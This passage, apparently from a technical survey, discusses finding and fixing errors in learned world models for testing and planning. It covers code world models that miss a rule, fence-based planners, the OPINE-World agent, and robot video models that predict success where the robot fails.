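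The search also has to be good. Talvitie (2015), in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning*, shows that DAgger may do badly with a planner that does not find near-optimal policies, and suggests a variant for one common type of planner. FalConN's solver had this kind of trouble on the levitating magnet. In the bound, such failures are part of ε_opt, which data about the target system do not directly reduce.

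But a more thorough search is not always better, because it can also be better at exploiting errors in the model. Vemula and colleagues replaced the full optimisation with one that improves the policy only in states from the exploration data. On the helicopter, this method learned a better policy than the original algorithm from the same amount of data, with far less computation. However, it depends more heavily on the exploration data, and a failure search limited in this way would probably miss failures far from that data.

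Minimising prediction error can also select the wrong model. Vemula and colleagues built a small decision problem in which only the first choice has a large effect on cost. The model class contained two models, one wrong only about the first choice and the other right only about that choice. Repeated fitting settled on the model that was wrong about the first choice, because it made fewer errors overall. This does not contradict the theorem, because neither model had a low error, but it shows that parameters can settle while the most important prediction stays wrong.

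To fix this, Vemula and colleagues weight each error by how much it changes the predicted future cost. In a counterexample loop, an error would then count only if it affected whether or when the model predicts a failure. This seems to suit testers, who do not care about small errors on a path that is safe by a wide margin. But it requires computing the future cost in the learned model, which Vemula and colleagues could do for small or linear systems but describe as difficult for large ones.

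### Neural networks

The theorem relies on no-regret guarantees, which mostly apply to convex problems, where a fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A linear model's error is convex in its coefficients, but a neural network's error is generally not convex in its weights, so retraining a network is not guaranteed to have low regret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly reports that, across reinforcement learning, methods based on tables or linear models have solid foundations, while convergence with deep networks is still an open problem.

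Recent work on performative prediction has removed a different obstacle, the requirement that the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. The standard convergence results depend on this condition, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes, but a search for the worst case breaks it. In the two-road example, moving *a* from 5 to 5.01 switches the replay from the dry road to the wet one, and the measurement drops from 6 to 4.

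Farina and Perdomo prove a result that needs no such condition. If a no-regret procedure produces a sequence of models, then a random choice among all of them is nearly stable, meaning that no single model would have had a much lower error on the data that these models generate. A single stable model may not exist, or may be computationally hard to find. This supports the use of averages in the helicopter theorem. But stability guarantees little for a tester, because the models with *a* close to 5 are stable in this sense and each of them produces another false alarm. The result also requires low regret, so it leaves the question open for networks.

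Some results cover networks or other flexible models under narrower conditions. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) describes an earlier guarantee for a neural network, which requires the error to be convex in the network's predictions but not in its weights. Squared error meets that requirement, but the guarantee again limits how strongly the data may respond to the model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) bounds the regret of repeatedly fitting models to a limited number of recent runs when the target system changes. The proof assumes dynamics that suit kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with recorded ones, and it does not extend to deep networks in general. The result suggests that discarding old data makes sense when the system changes, for example because a car's brakes wear. If the car does not change, discarding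 runs only makes it easier for old false alarms to return.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study models that are retrained when outcomes are known only for the cases they accept, as when a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. They show that retraining on these cases alone can undermine the guarantee of reaching a stable model. A loop that replays only predicted failures also lacks outcomes for the cases it doesn't replay, and exploration data supply some of them.

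Even a loop with no target system may not terminate. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) study the repair of a network that must itself satisfy a requirement. A verifier finds an input that violates the requirement, and the repair changes the weights so that the network is correct on that input and on all earlier ones. Old violations therefore cannot return, but new ones may keep appearing. They prove that the process terminates for linear models and for a single neuron of a common type, if the verifier always returns the worst violation. For whole networks with an unlimited range of inputs, they show that it can go on forever. They could not settle the question for networks with a limited range of inputs, the usual case in practice.

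## Code world models with a missing rule: what the data cannot reveal

Retraining a network changes many predictions at once, so correcting one error can cause another. A programmer can correct a simulator's code more precisely, by adding a rule for one situation and leaving the rest alone. A code world model is a simulator that a language model writes, usually in Python, from a description of a system and some recorded transitions. A planner then uses the simulator to search for good actions.

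Code world models are programs rather than neural networks, which makes it easier to see what a model can and cannot learn from data. A reader can check which rule is missing from the program. The program can also be exactly right everywhere else, whereas a network usually makes small errors everywhere that obscure the large error caused by a missing rule.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied code world models of board games, which are programs written by a language model. An acceptance test compares the program with the real game on every transition in a sample of random games. The language model receives any mismatches and rewrites the program until none are left or it runs out of attempts. This worked well when the rules were complete. In Connect Four, a planner using the program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves directly.

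Aguilar Martín then left a tiebreak rule out of the description of another game. The rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A program without the rule could score 100% on the test, and was at least 98% accurate even on the states its planner visited. Yet the planner won 40.4% of its games against an opponent that planned with the rule, compared with 49.5% when both sides planned with it.

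### A cart and a missing wall

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, asks the same question about continuous motion. A cart on a line has position *x* and speed *v*, and at each step the planner chooses a thrust *a* between −1 and 1:

*v*′ = *v* + 0.1·(3*a* − 0.3*v*)

*x*′ = *x* + 0.1·*v*′

If *x*′ reaches the wall, the cart stops there. A run starts near 0 and lasts 80 steps. The reward is about 0.3 per step to the left of −6 and about 1 per step to the right of 12, but a wall somewhere between 2 and 10 blocks the way to the larger reward. A planner whose model includes the wall goes left and earns 17.77 on average.

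The planner tries about 200 thrust sequences in the model, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again. When the model is a program that lacks the wall, the planner drives the cart to the right, where it hits the wall and stays. The program keeps predicting that the cart will roll on to the larger reward, so the planner keeps pushing. This happened in all 20 episodes at every wall position.

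An acceptance test of a hundred random runs would probably have missed the error. If a random run hits the wall with probability *r*, then *N* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. With the wall at 10, *r* is 0.0024, so a hundred runs all miss it with probability 0.9976¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79. Reducing this to 5% would take about 1,250 runs.

| Wall position | Random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss | Chance that 100 runs all miss | Planner's return without the wall in its model |
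|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | under 0.01% | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 1.1% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 32% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 79% | 0.94 |

The test detects the missing wall when the wall is close but usually misses it when the wall is far, and the planner loses nearly everything in both cases. Aguilar Martín checked the formula by running the 40-run test 300 times with the wall at 8. The test accepted the program without a wall 66.7% of the time, compared with the 66.2% predicted from a separate estimate of *r*.

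A program that omits the wall is exactly right until the cart reaches it. If no recorded run touched the wall, this program makes the same predictions on all the data as one that includes the wall. Neither a stricter tolerance nor a more sophisticated score computed from the same transitions can distinguish them. Only the written description or the language model's prior can favour the right one.

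Testing on a second, independent sample helps only because it adds runs. If each sample has 40 runs, the chance that both miss the wall is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰. For the wall at 8, this is 40%, compared with 63% for one sample. Across all the experiments, 650 programs matched their own samples perfectly, and 40 of them failed on an independent sample of the same size.

One run of the misled planner would have revealed the wall. This shows why half of the data in the helicopter theorem comes from the learned policy. Expert demonstrations would probably not have helped, because the planner that knew about the wall never touched it in 20 episodes. In a small game with hidden information, by contrast, competent play did reach the faulty part of the model.

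Aguilar Martín built that game, Beacon, so that a program with a faulty method of inferring the hidden state would pass a test of 2,000 random games without a mismatch. When one of those games was replaced with a game played by a trusted planner, the program produced four mismatches and was rejected.

The type of search matters too. Aguilar Martín also tried a planner that starts with a batch of random plans and repeatedly concentrates on the best ones. On the cart, its candidate plans rarely went beyond the wall, and it earned exactly the same reward with or without the wall in its model, so its runs would not have exposed the missing rule.

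A loop that replays only predicted failures would miss the wall for the same reason it missed the wet road. To find the wall, it also has to replay plans that the model predicts will succeed.

### Why a smooth model cannot hide a large error

The wall is easy to miss partly because it is a sudden change. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving its input by a distance *d* changes its output by at most *Ld*. (The same constant can limit how errors accumulate along a path, but here it limits how small a region an error can occupy.)

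Suppose the real system and the model both have Lipschitz constants of at most *L*, and their predictions differ by η at some point. At a distance *d* from that point, each prediction has changed by at most *Ld*, so they still differ by at least η − 2*Ld*. They therefore differ by more than a tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

(η − ε) / 2*L*

For the cart's equations without the wall, *L* is about 1.27. Ignoring the wall at 8 causes an error of about 4.2 in the test states. If a smooth model of a smooth system made an error that large at one point, its error would also exceed the tolerance of 0.01 everywhere within 4.19/(2 × 1.27) ≈ 1.65 units of that point in position, speed and thrust. To make this region a tenth as wide, *L* would have to be ten times as large.

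At the wall, the speed jumps to zero, so no finite *L* applies. A program without the wall can be exactly right for a cart that falls just short of it and still be wrong by 4.2 for one that just reaches it.

But a large region of error is easy to find only if the test runs go there. For the 40-run test, Aguilar Martín proved that, with 95% confidence, no accepted smooth model with *L* up to 5.77 can be wrong by 4.2 in a region near the start. Only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries fell in a box containing this region, so the guarantee covers very little of what the planner relies on.

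Smoothness also makes the wall harder to learn once it is in the data. When Aguilar Martín fitted a linear model to 3,200 transitions without a contact, its largest error away from the wall was about 10⁻¹⁴. Fitting the model to another sample of the same size, which included four contacts, raised that error to 0.012, and the model still predicted that the cart would go through the wall. A small neural network did not learn the wall either.

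There are other remedies besides code. A model that combines the known equations of motion with an adjustable threshold placed the wall at exactly 8.0 from the same four contacts. The separate modes in Kötz and Åkesson's neural surrogate serve a similar purpose, but the surrogate must also learn the motion in each mode.

### Repairing the program from contacts

Aguilar Martín next asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini to write the program from a description that included the equations of motion but left out the wall. Each model saw 30 of the 3,200 transitions from 40 random runs, and its program had to match all 3,200 to within 10⁻⁹. If the program failed, the model received up to 20 of the failing transitions and rewrote it, up to five times. Aguilar Martín repeated the procedure with a pendulum that hits a stop at a certain angle.

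When no run in the sample reached the wall or stop, the models always wrote a program without it, the test accepted the program, and the planner got stuck. When the sample did contain a contact, they wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 draws. It was usually a single line, such as one that returns position 8 and speed 0 whenever the next position is at least 8. (Many draws shared a sample. Counted by sample, the models wrote the exact rule every time on 50 of 56.)

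This repair is much better than what a network gets from one replay. A few contacts at particular speeds produced a rule that is correct at every speed, and the program's other predictions stayed exact.

Two of the six failures were local patches, and the test rejected both. One of them stopped the cart only if it was within 0.15 of the wall and moving no faster than 2.5. The other four programs had the correct stop for the pendulum but also an invented one on the other side, where no run in the sample had gone. All four passed the original test, and one happened to fail on an independent sample. If the requirement forbids hitting a stop, a counterexample loop should expose invented stops as false alarms.

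Repair also depends on the language model. In small trials, Qwen3-Coder repaired none of four samples that contained a contact, while Claude Sonnet tended to add a matching stop on the other side. In the board games, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version never recovered the omitted rule from examples, no matter how they were chosen. Aguilar Martín suggests that a sudden jump in a number may be easier to learn from data than a symbolic rule.

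### Two-dimensional regions

The third system is an object moving on a plane with two sticky circular patches. If its next position would be inside a patch, the object stays where it was and loses all its speed. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini wrote this rule correctly on the first attempt when the description included it, but failed in all 156 draws, which came from 20 distinct samples, when they had to learn it from contacts with the patches. The most common wrong rule stopped the object anywhere beyond a straight line at the patch's near edge.

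The 156 draws include extra guidance and square patches, two of the changes in the table below. Aguilar Martín made each change to test a possible explanation for the failure.

| Change | Explanation tested | Rule recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to describe the region first, more examples, three times as many rewrites | Poor prompt or small budget | 0 of 40 |
| Square patches | Curved boundaries are too hard | 0 of 40 |
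| Claude Sonnet instead of GPT-5.4 | A weakness of one model family | 0 of 3 |
| A statement that the rule depends on where the object would land | The model looks at the wrong variable | 0 of 40 |
| The object stops inside the patch | The data never show the patch's interior | 0 of 40 |
| The object stops on the patch's edge | The same, with about as many contacts as before | 0 of 40 |
| Contacts spread further around the patch | The data show too little of the boundary | 0 of 40 |

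An eighth change replaced the near patch with an endless band across the plane, so that the rule depended on only one coordinate. GPT-5.4 wrote a rule that stops the object anywhere beyond the band's near edge, and 19 of its 20 programs passed every test on sampled runs. The object can never cross the band, so the error is harmless and no run can show that the object could move freely on the far side. The trial could not be used to answer the question it was designed for.

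Two controls narrow down the cause. When GPT-5.4 was told that the patches were circles and where they were centred, it worked out the radius exactly in all 20 trials. When it was told only that they were circles, it recovered the rule in none of 20. An ordinary least-squares fit found the near circle's centre and radius to within 0.1 in 12 of the 20 samples, so the data were often good enough. When the contacts were spread further around the patch, the fit succeeded in all 20 samples, but GPT-5.4 still did not recover the rule in any of them.

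GPT-5.4 could therefore write the rule and calculate a missing constant, but it could not infer from the contacts what the rule was and where it applied. Knowing the shape alone was not enough. Aguilar Martín could not determine why. The model may be bad at fitting curves to numbers in a prompt, and it had no memory of its earlier attempts when it rewrote a program. A natural next experiment would be to give it a fitting tool.

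The least-squares fit had an advantage because it considered only circles. Without that restriction, no finite sample determines the shape of a patch. Suppose we draw the smallest convex region around all the sampled points where the object would have landed inside the patch. This region agrees with every transition in the sample but is smaller than the patch. More contacts narrow the possibilities, but choosing among them still requires an assumption about which shapes are plausible.

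### Fencing off the error

A planner can also work around a missing rule without anyone identifying it. After each real step, Aguilar Martín's modified planner compares the result with the prediction. If they differ, it places a fence at the position the model wrongly predicted, which for the cart is just beyond the wall. When an imagined path later comes within ε of a fence, the planner ignores all rewards after that point on the path.

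On the cart and the pendulum, one contact was enough at every position of the wall or stop, because a path along a line cannot go around it. However, time was lost before that contact. With the wall at 2, the cart hit it after about 12 of the 80 steps and then went left. With the wall at 10, the cart took about 29 steps to hit it, and the planner earned 3.88 instead of 0.94, still far below 17.77.

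In two dimensions, a path can go around a fence, so the planner may need several fences. A new fence helps only if it is more than ε from every earlier one. The number of helpful fences therefore cannot exceed the packing number, the largest number of points that fit in the set of possible fence positions with every pair more than ε apart. On a circle of radius 1 with ε = 0.5, the packing number is 12, because 12 equally spaced points are 0.518 apart and 13 would be 0.479 apart.

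If the possible fence positions form a set of dimension *p* and diameter *D*, the packing number grows at most in proportion to (2*D*/ε)^*p*. Halving ε roughly doubles this limit for a curve, quadruples it for a surface and multiplies it by eight for a three-dimensional boundary. Each new fence also requires a real contact, which may be acceptable when a cart touches a soft wall but not when a car hits a pedestrian.

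The bound does not limit repeated contacts at the same place, which caused most of the trouble on the plane. With the patches at their furthest positions, the planner got stuck in 7 of 20 episodes. In one episode, it placed 24 fences at the same point. When a fence is very close, every imagined path ends at the first step, and the planner breaks the tie by choosing the path that ends furthest from the fence. That path can lead through the patch as easily as around it. Aguilar Martín suggests recording which side of the fence is safe, but has not tested this.

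A correction made with a fence stays in place, which is an advantage over retraining a network. But fences only mark where the planner should distrust the model. They don't improve the model's predictions, and a fence around one patch gives the planner no information about an identical patch elsewhere.

### OPINE-World: stopping to collect related counterexamples

A program that learns a general rule can apply it to new objects. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) built an agent that does this while playing ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The agent receives only the screen image and any rewards, so it has to discover the objects, rules and goal by acting.

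Claude Opus 4.8 writes a Python program that identifies objects in the image and predicts rewards and the effect of each action. Claude also keeps plain-language notes on ideas too uncertain to program. The program must reproduce every transition recorded so far before the agent uses it to plan. If a prediction is then wrong, the agent abandons the plan and briefly collects related counterexamples. Claude rewrites the program using all of them together, which should make it less likely that the rewrite fixes only one case.

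Courtis and colleagues call this goal-directed falsification. A plan that works brings the agent closer to the goal, and one that fails exposes an error in a part of the model that matters for reaching it. The misled cart planner also exposed an important error, but it could not use what happened.

Some rules never appear in a plan because the program doesn't represent them. To find these, the agent counts the effects of each action on each type of object in each context. Suppose a player tries to move right ten times but moves only six times. In a deterministic game, identical situations must have identical results, so the mixed results mean that the description of the situation leaves out a relevant condition, in this case whether there is a wall on the right.

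The agent measures the mixture with entropy, after adding one to each count so that a few observations don't look conclusive. With only two possible effects, entropy ranges from 0 to 1, and the ten moves score 0.98. Separating blocked moves from open ones lowers the average to 0.59, and it falls towards 0 as each group gains more results that agree. This separates situations that the model had wrongly treated as one, as splitting cells does in CEGAR. It would separate wet roads from dry ones only if the recorded state showed some sign of the rain.

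A separate critic reviews the code on scheduled rounds, looking for constants that fit only one level and generalisations that the data do not support. If settling a doubt requires new observations, the critic suggests an experiment. This could catch an invented stop like the pendulum's, which agreed with all the recorded data.

The table shows results on the 25 public games. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number humans need.

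| System | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Games completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | 78.4% | 160 | 20 |
| OPINE-World without effect counts | 58.2% | 126 | 12 |
| Best of the other systems compared | 63.7% | 146 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% without OPINE-World. The comparison left out systems built on much stronger language models. One of those systems, NVIDIA's NOOA, had reported 85.1% by late July 2026.

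Without the effect counts, the agent often repeated familiar actions and never discovered a rule it needed, even when the rest of its program was right. This supports exploring where the model is uncertain as well as where its plans lead. Random exploration was a poor substitute, and often disrupted plans that the agent already knew enough to carry out. The experiments did not separately test the pause to collect related counterexamples, so its contribution is unclear.

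Courtis and colleagues tested only deterministic games with discrete actions. In a noisy system, ten identical attempts can have mixed results even if no condition is missing, and the agent could waste many actions looking for one. They also note that a model that reproduces every recorded transition can still be wrong about objects the agent has never encountered.

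## Robot world models that predict success where the robot fails

An action-conditioned robot world model takes a camera image and a sequence of robot actions, and generates a video of what happens next. Because the model is a video network, a reader can't find its errors by inspecting code, as they could find a missing wall in a program. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot's gripper misses a piece of fruit, but a model given the same actions generates a video of a successful grasp. This is a missed failure, so a loop that replays only predicted failures would never try these actions on the robot.

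The usual explanation is that the training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Suppose every recorded driver who approaches an obstacle brakes hard and stops. A model that ignores the brake pedal and always predicts a stop fits these data perfectly. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that if the data contain only one action for each situation, then for every model that uses the action there is another that ignores it and fits equally well. A trained network may still learn about actions from similar situations, but it can fit the data without doing so.

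In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the resulting error optimism bias and measure it as the share of failing action sequences that a model predicts will succeed. They altered successful sequences in six ways, such as loosening the grip or releasing too early. A 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo predicted failure for 48.7% of the altered sequences. Further training on successful runs of a humanoid robot raised its score on normal tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered the share of failures it predicted to 23.1%. A 14-billion-parameter version predicted 12.8% of the failures both before and after such training.

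These figures may overstate the bias, because Yang and colleagues inferred from basic physics that the altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues tested the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, 1,196 of 1,680 runs still succeeded, including more than half of those with the strongest alterations. Some of the optimistic predictions may therefore be correct, although the two teams used different tasks.

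Models also make errors that have little to do with success. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models predict the movement of objects, using many clips of failed grasps. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than the error from using a still picture as the prediction, and two models did worse than the picture. If the requirement is that a cup must not tip over, a model that always predicts the cup will stay standing will never predict a violation.

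The Veo video model, however, had the opposite bias in ordinary scenes, where it predicted too few successes. *GreenWAM* (2026) presents a robot policy that also predicts the results of its actions. In 19 of 20 sampled failures in uncluttered scenes, the policy correctly predicted the bad outcome and acted anyway. In scenes with random changes, 13 of 20 failures came from the policy misreading the scene. Searching such a model for failures may therefore work well in familiar scenes but poorly in new ones.

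### Few failures to replay

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, give figures from which one can work out what a loop would find. They ran recorded actions from 50 real attempts, 30 successful and 20 failed, in a video model called Ctrl-World. They did this with two versions of the model:

| Data used to fine-tune the model | Failures predicted | Failures missed | Successes predicted as failures |
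|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| Expert demonstrations and the policy's own runs | 19 | 1 | 4 |

With the first version, a loop that replays every predicted failure would make 11 replays, confirm nine failures and correct two false alarms. It would provide no data on the 11 failures that the model missed. The second version gives two more false alarms but misses only one failure. This is better for the loop because replays can correct false alarms.

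Guo and colleagues found the missed failures by replaying in the opposite direction, from the real robot to the model. This takes no extra robot time if someone has kept recordings of failures. Duan and colleagues built a benchmark on the same idea, with 335 recordings of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts that people made by hand or by remote control fail. Duan and colleagues report that models can reproduce the arm's motion accurately and still get the outcome wrong.

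Guo and colleagues used their model to improve a policy on a real arm. In each of two rounds, they ran the policy 50 times on each of five kinds of task and retrained the world model on all the real runs so far. They also kept training it on its original, broader data set, which played a similar role to the exploration data in the helicopter theorem. They then used the model to generate 500 runs per task, and trained the policy on the real successes and the generated runs that a separate network classified as successful. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, of which they attribute 11.6 to the generated runs.

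In this loop, the filter discards a run when the model wrongly predicts failure, but keeps it as training data for the policy when the model wrongly predicts success. A stricter filter helps when a generated video looks doubtful, but only the next round of real runs can expose a convincing video of a grasp that would have failed.

### CureWM: altering successful demonstrations

Waiting for a good policy to fail is slow. Xu and colleagues ran one in a simulator 8,000 times and got 238 failures, about one in every 34 runs. Their method, CureWM, produces failures deliberately by altering successful demonstrations. It divides a demonstration into approach, grasp, carry and place, and changes the actions from a chosen moment onwards. It uses the six kinds of alteration from MiraBench, each at several levels of severity, such as loosening the grip slightly in one run and a lot in another.

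The simulator or robot then executes the altered actions, and the outcome determines the label. In simulation, 242 of 810 runs failed. CureWM adds both the failures and the successes to the original data and fine-tunes the whole network, without changing its architecture or training objective. CureWM can correct failures that the model misses because it doesn't rely on the model to predict where failures will happen.

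Xu and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a model that scores how likely each action sequence is to succeed. After training on the original data alone, the model scored 80% of failing sequences above 0.5. With CureWM, that share fell to 30% in the main trial and averaged 38% over four training runs.

These values can also show whether searching the model is worthwhile. The test set had 484 failing and 1,196 successful sequences. If a tester replayed every sequence with a value of 0.5 or less, the model without CureWM would give them 470 sequences, of which only 99 (21%) fail. That is worse than choosing sequences at random, which would give 29%. With CureWM, the tester would replay about 790 sequences, of which 338 (43%) fail, but false alarms would also rise from 371 to about 450.

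A low rate of missed failures can therefore be misleading. On a different group of LIBERO tasks, the model missed only 2.5% of failures after CureWM, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes. Its miss rate was just as low before CureWM, so CureWM contributed little to it. A model that always predicts failure would miss no failures, but it would be useless for choosing replays.

Xu and colleagues also tried CureWM on a real arm that picks up a cup and puts it down, using Ctrl-World as the model. They trained Ctrl-World on 90 failures, 24 successes with a tilted wrist and 31 unaltered successes. Because Ctrl-World doesn't output a value, they checked whether its final predicted images were closer to a recorded success or to a recorded failure. They tested it on 30 held-out failures from two sessions. The model trained only on unaltered successes predicted images closer to a success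 for 27 of them (90%), while the model trained with CureWM did so for 10 (33%).

The comparison is uneven because the CureWM model trained on 145 runs and the other on 31. Adding only the 24 successes with a tilted wrist did not change the count in the first session, which suggests that the failures made the difference. The automatic measure also seems to overcount successes. Three people watched generated videos of the 15 failures from the first session without knowing which model had made each video. By majority vote, they judged eight to be successes before CureWM and none after it, while the automatic measure counted 13 and six.

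Retraining can make the robot worse at other tasks. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the same network predicts outcomes and chooses the robot's actions. After brief training on altered grasps, the robot's success at opening drawers fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training brought it back to 26.

### Which failures to collect

CureWM's failures may be more useful than a policy's own, as well as cheaper to produce. Xu and colleagues compared 140 of each on LIBERO. Both models also trained on the same 580 successful altered runs. The table shows the average values they gave to failing and successful actions in a separate test:

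| Failures added to the original data | Failing actions | Successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 from the policy's own runs | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 from altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered both values by similar amounts, so the model became more pessimistic but hardly better at telling the two apart. This may be because an altered run starts the same way as a successful run, so the difference in outcome must come from the later actions. A failed policy run usually differs from a successful one from the first step, which makes the cause of failure harder to identify.

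But the test consisted of altered demonstrations of the same six kinds, which favours models trained on them. Guo and colleagues tested on real attempts, and training on the policy's own runs removed almost all the missed failures. The best training data therefore seem to depend on which actions the model will be used to evaluate. A policy's own runs are the natural choice for estimating how often that policy fails. A counterexample search can try actions that the policy would never choose, so its model also needs training on altered demonstrations.

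The altered runs that succeed are worth keeping too. In a longer training run, the full method reached a gap of 0.282, compared with 0.152 without the successful altered runs. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered run a failure without checking the outcome, the gap was 0.103, and the model undervalued successful actions. This suggests replaying a few milder and stronger versions of each counterexample in a counterexample loop. In the car example, stops from 20 m/s with light, medium and hard braking would show how hard the car must brake to avoid the crash, which a single replay can't show.

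Someone still has to decide what to alter, because repairing a model on one kind of failure doesn't guarantee that it will predict another. When Xu and colleagues left wrist tilts out of training, the share of wrist-tilt failures that the model missed fell from 83% to 75% in one set of runs but rose from 58% to 70% in another. On the real arm, training on failures with the cup did not clearly help with picking up cubes.

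Simulation is an easy way to cover more kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues generated about 62,000 simulated runs by changing the position, angle and timing of successful grasps. Fine-tuning one model on a selection of these runs reduced its error in predicting object movement by 25%, and adding two training objectives raised the reduction only to 28%. The generated videos also matched recordings of real failures more closely, but that test measured image quality, not whether the model predicted the right outcome. Training another model, DreamDojo, on the same data increased its error in predicting object movement by more than a fifth.

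### Right success rate, wrong failure

A model that predicts the right number of failures can still be wrong about how they happen. *WorldFailBench*, on which Zhang and colleagues found that models understate drops in success, also tests whether models get this right. In its tests, a policy chooses its actions from the images the world model generates, so if the images are wrong, the policy may act differently than it would in the real scene. Replay here means running the same policy from the same start, and its actions may differ from those in the model's prediction.

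The benchmark has ten tasks in LIBERO, 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, and two real-world tasks for a humanoid robot, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. Zhang and colleagues made 50 reference runs for each combination of task and policy, 6,900 in all, and matching runs in the world models. They labelled each failure by type and stage. In a planning failure, the robot pursued the wrong goal, such as reaching for the basket instead of the cloth. In an execution failure, it pursued the right goal but didn't achieve it, for example because it dropped the cloth.

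On RoboTwin, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each world model reproduced the differences between five policies. DW05 tracked success rates best, with an average correlation of 0.60 with the simulator. Its correlation was 0.46 for the frequency of planning failures, 0.35 for execution failures and only 0.05 for the stages at which policies failed. Chance explains little of the mismatch, because a second set of simulator runs correlated with the first at 0.94 for success rates and 0.90 for stages.

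In one task, a policy sorts blocks by size. In the simulator, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, it failed while grasping in 6% and while placing in 46%. An engineer relying on DreamDojo would try to improve placing, when the main problem was grasping.

A confirmed failure can hide such an error. If the model predicts that the robot will drop a block while placing it, and the robot instead fails to pick it up, the predicted and real runs both violate the requirement. The basic loop then reports a confirmed failure and stops without correcting the model. Testers should compare the stage and type of each failure as well as the verdict.

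The models are also unreliable near the boundary between success and failure, where the Concord team found its missed failure. When Zhang and colleagues rotated a bottle from −60° to −80°, one policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted a rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points. Across all such pairs of scenes, the best model for each kind of change correctly predicted the direction of the change in success rate for 69% of changes in position, 59% in orientation and 76% in size. Replays chosen near the predicted boundary may therefore be far from the real one.

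### World Action Verifier: choosing which actions to try

A common way to find where a model needs data is to train several copies and look for actions on which their predictions disagree. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Action Verifier* that such uncertainty estimates are least reliable where data are scarce. If every copy was trained only on successful grasps, they may all predict that a weak grip will hold, so the method would not select that grip for testing.

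World Action Verifier brings in information from outside the world model. It splits the probability of a next state *s*′, given the current state *s* and action *a*, into two factors:

*p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s*′ | *s*) · *p*(*a* | *s*, *s*′)

The first factor is plausibility, or how likely the new state is to follow from the old one under any action. A network can learn this from ordinary videos, which are plentiful because they don't have to include a record of a robot's actions. The second is reachability, or whether the given action would produce the change. An inverse model estimates this by inferring which action leads from the old state to the new one. It can ignore everything except the features that the action affects, such as the gripper and the object it touches.

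In each round, a generator proposes several plausible future states, and the inverse model infers an action for each. The world model then predicts the result of each action. World Action Verifier executes the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state, and retrains both models on what happens. For example, the generator may propose a cup lying on its side, and the inverse model may infer a sideways push. If the world model predicts that the push will leave the cup upright, it is worth trying.

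Liu and colleagues analysed a simplified linear system to show why inferring an action with an inverse model can be easier than predicting a whole scene with a world model. Suppose the state has 100 variables, ten of which are enough to infer an action of four numbers. With 200 recorded transitions, and if noise affects both models equally, their formula gives an expected squared error for the world model that is at least 245 times the error caused by the inverse model. With 2,000 transitions, the factor is still about 136. The advantage disappears if different actions produce the same visible change, because the inverse model then can't identify the action from the change.

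*World Action Verifier* reports that, in nine simulated tasks, its method learned about twice as efficiently from data as existing methods, and policies trained with its world models did 22% better. In a simple grid world, random selection mostly picked ordinary movements and rarely the interactions with objects that the model needed to learn. *OnlineWM* (2026) takes a related approach, using a simulator to find errors tied to particular actions and retraining the model on them.

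The generator is unlikely to propose an outcome unlike anything in its videos, and a mistake by the inverse model can waste a run. The method also looks for prediction errors of any kind, many of which are unrelated to safety. To search for failures that the world model misses, a tester could keep only the proposed states that violate the requirement and try the actions for which the model predicts a safe result, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

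### Replaying on a physical robot

On a real robot, the most informative action may also be the most dangerous. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* notes that testing safety on hardware is often infeasible because the tests can endanger people and equipment. In one of its generated videos, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touches a person's hand. In another, a robot closes a laptop that has scissors lying on it. The Gemini Robotics Team reproduced these cases with props, but cautions that props can't fully represent real situations. A policy that works from camera images may react differently to an artificial hand than to a real one.

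Even harmless replays take work. Guo and colleagues' two rounds required 500 real runs, with people resetting the scene and watching the robot. Conditions can also change between sessions. In Xu and colleagues' second cup session, three of the four models at first failed a check of how accurately they rendered the scene. The team had to train all four models further on ten of the session's 20 successful demonstrations, leaving ten for the test. Testers who skip this check and further training may mistake a change in the scene for a model's error about the robot's actions.

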